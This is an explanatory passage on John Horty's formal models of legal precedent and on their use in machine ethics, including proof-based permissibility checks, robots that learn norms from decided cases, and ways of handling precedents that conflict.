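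Horty explains why Jack can change a rule only in this way, even if he thinks other changes would improve it. A court can meet Raz and Simpson's conditions exactly when its decision is consistent with the earlier ranking of reasons. Jack can add the homework exception because Jo left open whether unfinished homework ranks above age, but he can't require a finished dinner because she ruled out ranking unfinished dinner above age. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty's 2015 article on the two models, established this equivalence and described courts as building a shared priority ordering piece by piece.

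The equivalence explains the conditions on changing rules only if courts have good reason to respect earlier rankings. Consistency is not enough of a reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, because treating a second person as wrongly as the first is a poor kind of equality. Horty defends precedent as one sensible way to combine the values of many judges into a ranking they can all use, without claiming that it is the best way. The ranking can depend on the order in which cases arrive. If Jack had heard Emma's request first and refused because of her dinner, the household would have started with the opposite ranking.

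A practical worry is that a judge who dislikes a precedent can nearly always find some new fact. In the reason model, a single new factor against the earlier winner may be enough to free the court, however slight the factor seems. The model limits this by counting only factors, but it takes the list of factors as given, and lawyers often argue about what belongs on that list. In the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposing snail in the bottle, the important fact could be that the manufacturer made a drink, something people consume, or any article that could injure someone. The precedent would apply to a different range of cases under each description.

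In *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), Horty also connects the model to default logic. A judge with no precedents to follow would weigh reasons by her own priorities, as default logic describes. Precedents constrain her by settling some of those priorities in advance. So the rules that courts announce can be defeasible after all, and the reason model can be restated as an account of how such rules bind.

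### Facts that come in degrees

Factors are either present or absent, but many legally important facts, such as a length of time or a sum of money, come in degrees. Horty extended his models to such facts in 2019 and found, to his surprise, that the reason model became equivalent to the a fortiori model.

The household example shows why. Suppose Emma spent 30 minutes on chores, and Jo let her stay up only because she was nine. Another nine-year-old, otherwise alike, spent 20 minutes on chores. Jack may refuse to let this child stay up, even though Jo didn't rely on Emma's chores. Once chores come in degrees, "she did no more than 20 minutes" can serve as a reason to refuse. Emma's case didn't contain that reason, so Jo never ranked age above it. The same reasoning applies whenever a new case is even slightly weaker in any respect, so the parents are bound only when it is at least as strong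 in every respect, as in the a fortiori model.

This doesn't happen with simple factors, because the absence of a factor in a child's favour doesn't automatically count as a factor against her. In *Modifying the reason model*, which PhilPeople dates to 2020, Horty changed the model to separate it from the a fortiori model again. He returns to the problem in the last chapter of the 2025 book. His remedy is to refine the priority ordering that a decision creates. Any such remedy has to stop every small shortfall from becoming a new reason that the earlier court never considered.

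Prakken later analysed both versions mathematically. He gave simple tests for whether past cases force a decision, based on the relevant differences between each precedent and the new case. He also noted that the models could be useful outside common law countries, since lawyers elsewhere may want to know what a body of past decisions implies.

### Responses and extensions

Cambridge University Press published the book online in January 2025. In an endorsement on the publisher's page (Horty 2025), the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls it "both clever and insightful" and recommends it to anyone interested in legal reasoning. An endorsement is weaker evidence of a book's merits than an independent review, although Schroeder was one of the philosophers whose account of exclusion Horty had rejected.

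Other researchers have relaxed the model's assumptions, including the requirement that past decisions be consistent with one another. Real courts sometimes contradict each other, and once they do, no new decision can make the whole set consistent, so the original test can't be used to decide new cases. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studied a more general version that Horty had suggested and found that it still gives sensible results when precedents conflict. She has since worked with Horty on machine ethics.

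The basic model also leaves out the hierarchy of courts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalizes precedent so that a decision can bind a court only if it came earlier and from a court with authority over that one. A ruling of the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, for example, but not the reverse. Even then, the ruling may lose its force if a court with the power to do so has overruled it or if the judges who made it ignored a binding precedent.

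*Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal to use formally verified law in training legal AI, applies the reason model to an open-textured predicate, "vehicle". Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat a motorised scooter as a vehicle if it is dangerous in the same way and the only opposing reason is that people ride it for fun. A child's tricycle is not a vehicle, because there is no reason to prohibit it. An ambulance has an emergency function that the first court did not weigh, so the later court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking of reasons for later cases.

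## What has he contributed to machine ethics, and what has he said about AI?

Other researchers applied Horty's logic to robots well before he took up the subject. Machine ethics is the attempt to build AI systems that can reason about what they ought to do. In 2005 and 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed basing it on deontic logic. They argued that nobody could simply give a robot Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and tell it to obey, because machines at that time could not work directly with natural language and needed norms in a more exact form.

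### Proving that an action is permissible

The three chose Horty's stit-based account of what agents ought to do. The logician Yuko Murakami had turned it into a set of axioms, which a computer can use to search for proofs. In the team's scheme, human overseers choose an ethical code and write it in the logic. The robot may act only if software can prove from the code that the action is permissible. If the software can't determine whether the action is permissible, the robot stops and consults the overseers.

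Their example was an imaginary hospital with two robots and two patients. One patient was on life support but recovering, and the other needed very expensive pain medication. A crude utilitarian code might require a robot to disconnect the first patient and use her organs to save several other people. The overseers would choose a code that forbids this, so the robot would be unable to prove that the action was permitted.

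Such a proof shows only that an action fits the code, so if the overseers write a bad code, the robot can prove that a bad action is permissible. The overseers also have to write the code by hand and foresee its exceptions. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) identify this as the main weakness of such "top-down" systems. Despite these problems, researchers have continued to develop the approach. Bringsjord's group moved on to richer logics, and other researchers built LogiKEy, a framework for encoding ethical theories so that automated provers can test them.

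Some recent designs use Horty's default logic instead. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a system that starts from a general theory of reasons. For example, harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport. The system uses its current observations to derive a smaller set of reasons and priorities for its situation, then applies Horty's rules of inference to work out which types of action are justified.

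Disputes about Horty's logic also apply to systems like this. At a 2023 seminar on norms and AI, the philosopher Aleks Knoks objected that Horty treats an excluded reason as if it had been cancelled. In Raz's school example, the effect on public education arguably remains a valid reason, but one that Colin has promised to set aside. The difference could matter for a machine that has to explain its decisions, since "I had promised to ignore that" is a different explanation from "that was never a reason".

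### Learning norms case by case

In 2022, Horty and the Maryland philosopher Ilaria Canavotto proposed their own way of giving machines norms in a conference paper, *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*. Writing norms by hand is slow. The main alternative, which researchers call "bottom-up", is to train a system on large amounts of data. Delphi, for example, is a neural network trained on ethical judgements written in ordinary language, and it handles new situations well. But it is hard to tell which norms such a network has learned, or to justify its decisions.

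Canavotto and Horty's hybrid borrows from the common law, where judges build up a body of law by deciding one dispute at a time. Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, describes how the machine would work:

1. It collects individual decisions, either by observing people or by using machine learning to extract the facts from written documents.
2. It records each decision in a logical notation.
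3. It applies the reason model to find out what the record requires in a new situation.

Each decision is simple enough for a person to check, and nobody has to write down the whole code in advance. Canavotto called the resulting body of norms "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances" in a summary for the seminar, published in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023).

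One of the paper's examples is a robot childminder. Suppose the robot looks after the children from Horty's household example and follows Jo and Jack's decisions about bedtime. Eventually a child's request will involve something neither parent has considered, such as a school trip early the next morning. A judge would decide the case and so set a new precedent. The robot's designers would have to choose whether it should do the same or ask a parent. Asking seems safer and adds a human decision to the record, but a childminder that asked about every new circumstance would not be much help.

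The paper's other example is a choice between possible recipients of a donor organ, where a mistake would be far more serious than a child's late bedtime. Canavotto and Horty used both examples to show how the reason model could guide decisions outside the law. They only proposed collecting cases automatically, and the robot childminder was a possible application rather than a working machine.

Other hybrids also learn from cases. An earlier system, GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, derives general principles about which ethical considerations matter more from experts' verdicts on particular dilemmas. Alcaraz and colleagues instead estimate a numerical weight for each reason. Their genetic algorithm tries many sets of weights, keeps and varies those that best reproduce known verdicts, and applies the result to new cases. With weights, a system can add up several small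 reasons and reach a verdict where precedent would leave the matter open. But each weight depends on the training cases as a whole, whereas a person can look up and dispute the particular decisions behind a ranking in the reason model.

### Who supplies the factors?

The robot also needs a list of factors, which the reason model doesn't provide. Canavotto and Horty partly address this in two papers published in 2023. The first deals with open-textured predicates, which are concepts whose application people can dispute, such as "tidied up". It arranges factors in a hierarchy. Base-level factors, such as whether a child made the bed, are at the bottom, and nobody disputes whether they apply. They support or oppose intermediate factors such as "tidied up", which in turn bear on the final decision. A decision about any of these steps can then act as a precedent.

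Bench-Capon objected that intermediate factors have no legal standing. Knowledge engineers devised them to describe how judges had resolved issues in past cases, and nothing suggests that judges use or would acknowledge them. Canavotto and Horty replied in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023) with another story about Emma and Max. Their parents agree that whether a child gets ice cream depends on how the child has behaved at home and at school.

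| | Emma | Max |
|---|---|---|
| At home | Folded her clothes but threw toys on the floor | Made his bed |
| At school | Handed in homework but was inattentive | Interrupted his teacher |
| Request for ice cream | Jo agrees | Jack must decide |

Jo reasons that Emma tidied her room by folding her clothes, and so behaved at home. She accepts that Emma misbehaved at school, but counts good behaviour at home as more important. Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack must let him have ice cream. Without the intermediate steps, Jo's decision would rank folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive. That ranking would not apply to Max, who made his bed and interrupted a teacher. The two cases would have nothing in common, so Jack could refuse.

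Removing the steps can also create obligations. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive. Jo decides that the homework makes up for the inattention, so Emma behaved at school, and allows her ice cream because Emma also behaved at home. Max folded his clothes and was inattentive, but handed in no homework. With the steps, Jack may refuse Max ice cream, since Max misbehaved at school and Emma did not. Without them, Jo's only reason is the folded clothes, which she has ranked above inattention, so Jack must allow Max ice cream.

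Bench-Capon thought this second result came from a faulty way of removing the steps, and that the homework should count as part of Jo's reason. Canavotto and Horty answered that parents expect homework and don't give treats for it, and that handing it in only stops bad behaviour at school from counting against Emma. They called the homework an "enabler", Dancy's term for something that lets something else count as a reason without being a reason itself. They conceded that the standard reason model can't represent enablers and left the problem to future work.

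They did not contest Bench-Capon's view of the law itself, saying they lacked the expertise. Their aim was to understand reasoning about norms in general, including in AI ethics. They also accepted that if Jack and Jo disagreed about the hierarchy, rankings of its intermediate factors would have little force, and argued that the same is true of base-level factors. They therefore answered the question of who supplies the factors by saying that people already broadly share them, at least in areas such as family life.

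That is plausible for bed-making and tidiness, but less so for allocating organs, where people disagree about whether a patient's age or past drinking should count at all. A robot also has to recognise the factors. If it uses a neural network to judge whether the bed counts as made, that step brings back some of the opacity the hybrid was meant to avoid, although a parent can check one such judgement more easily than a whole network.

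The hierarchy may also help explain a machine's decisions. Some researchers treat a system's training data as precedents and defend a new prediction by citing a similar past case. At a workshop in York in November 2023, which the University of Maryland described in *Ilaria and Jeff at workshop in York*, Canavotto presented an alternative that builds an argument upwards from the facts: Max made his bed, so he tidied up, so he behaved at home. The argument describes how a machine reached its decision if the machine actually decides in this way. But if a neural network made the decision and other software added the argument later, the argument may be a good justification without describing the real cause.

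### Whose decisions count, and what if they conflict?

A court has authority over the people before it, and judges know which earlier courts bind them, but a childminding robot has no such system. Thölke points out that if the robot's record combined decisions from several families, the parents would be very unlikely to agree on everything. The original reason model can't handle conflicts between their decisions.

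Canavotto's more general version can handle a record that contains conflicts. Roughly, it allows a new decision if it adds no new conflict to the record. If one parent has ranked age above an unfinished dinner and another has done the opposite, the robot may follow either. This keeps one disagreement from making the whole record useless, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail. Keeping a separate record for each household would avoid many conflicts, though not those between two parents. It also wouldn't work for a hospital that must treat all its patients by the same standards. Canavotto developed the model further in a 2025 article, *Reasoning with Inconsistent Precedents*.

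Thölke points out another limit of the reason model, which allows only two outcomes because a court finds either for the plaintiff or for the defendant. A robot may have to choose the least bad of several options, and it can't do so if the model labels them all "bad". Thölke's thesis combines several existing extensions of the model to deal with such problems.

Horty continues to work on how machines acquire norms in a project based in Austria, though Canavotto's publication list shows no joint paper with him after 2023. WWTF lists him as a co-principal investigator on *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, which has a grant of €594,956 running from December 2024 to November 2028. The project, with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis, aims to translate large codes of norms into logic automatically, with the help of large language models, and to build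 complex norms from simple decisions. Language models can now handle norms in ordinary language, so one premise of the 2005 work no longer holds. But they have not made it easier to see which norms a trained system follows, which was the other half of Canavotto and Horty's case for a hybrid.

### Public statements and the planned AI degree

Horty's public remarks about AI mostly concern this research. He described his subject for the York workshop as the everyday reasoning about norms that robotic assistants would need "just to help us with simple tasks". As an organiser of the 2023 seminar, he also put his name to a report stating that reasoning about norms can, and arguably should, play a crucial role in building autonomous agents. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment, regulation or catastrophic risk.

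A 2022 announcement from his university describes his aims more broadly. In it, Weiss wrote that Horty aims to show how autonomous AI systems can reason about norms "in real time", and that his work might eventually lead to tools that help people think through legal and moral problems. Neither the childminder proposal nor the ice-cream example tests speed, so "real time" is best read as a goal. Weiss also wrote that Horty was working with colleagues to organise a centre on ethics and AI at Maryland.

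In August 2024, Weiss reported that Horty was also directing the development of a B.A. in AI at the university, which would combine technical training with the study of human values and culture. The degree had not opened by April 2026, when *A Human-Centered Approach to AI* (Weiss, 2026) described a proposed interdisciplinary B.A. in human-centered AI as "currently in development". A philosophy course called "AI and the Human Experience" was to be its gateway. Fabrizio Cariani, who chairs the philosophy department and has taught the course, discussed the plans in the article. The article does not mention Horty, so it is unclear whether he was still directing them.
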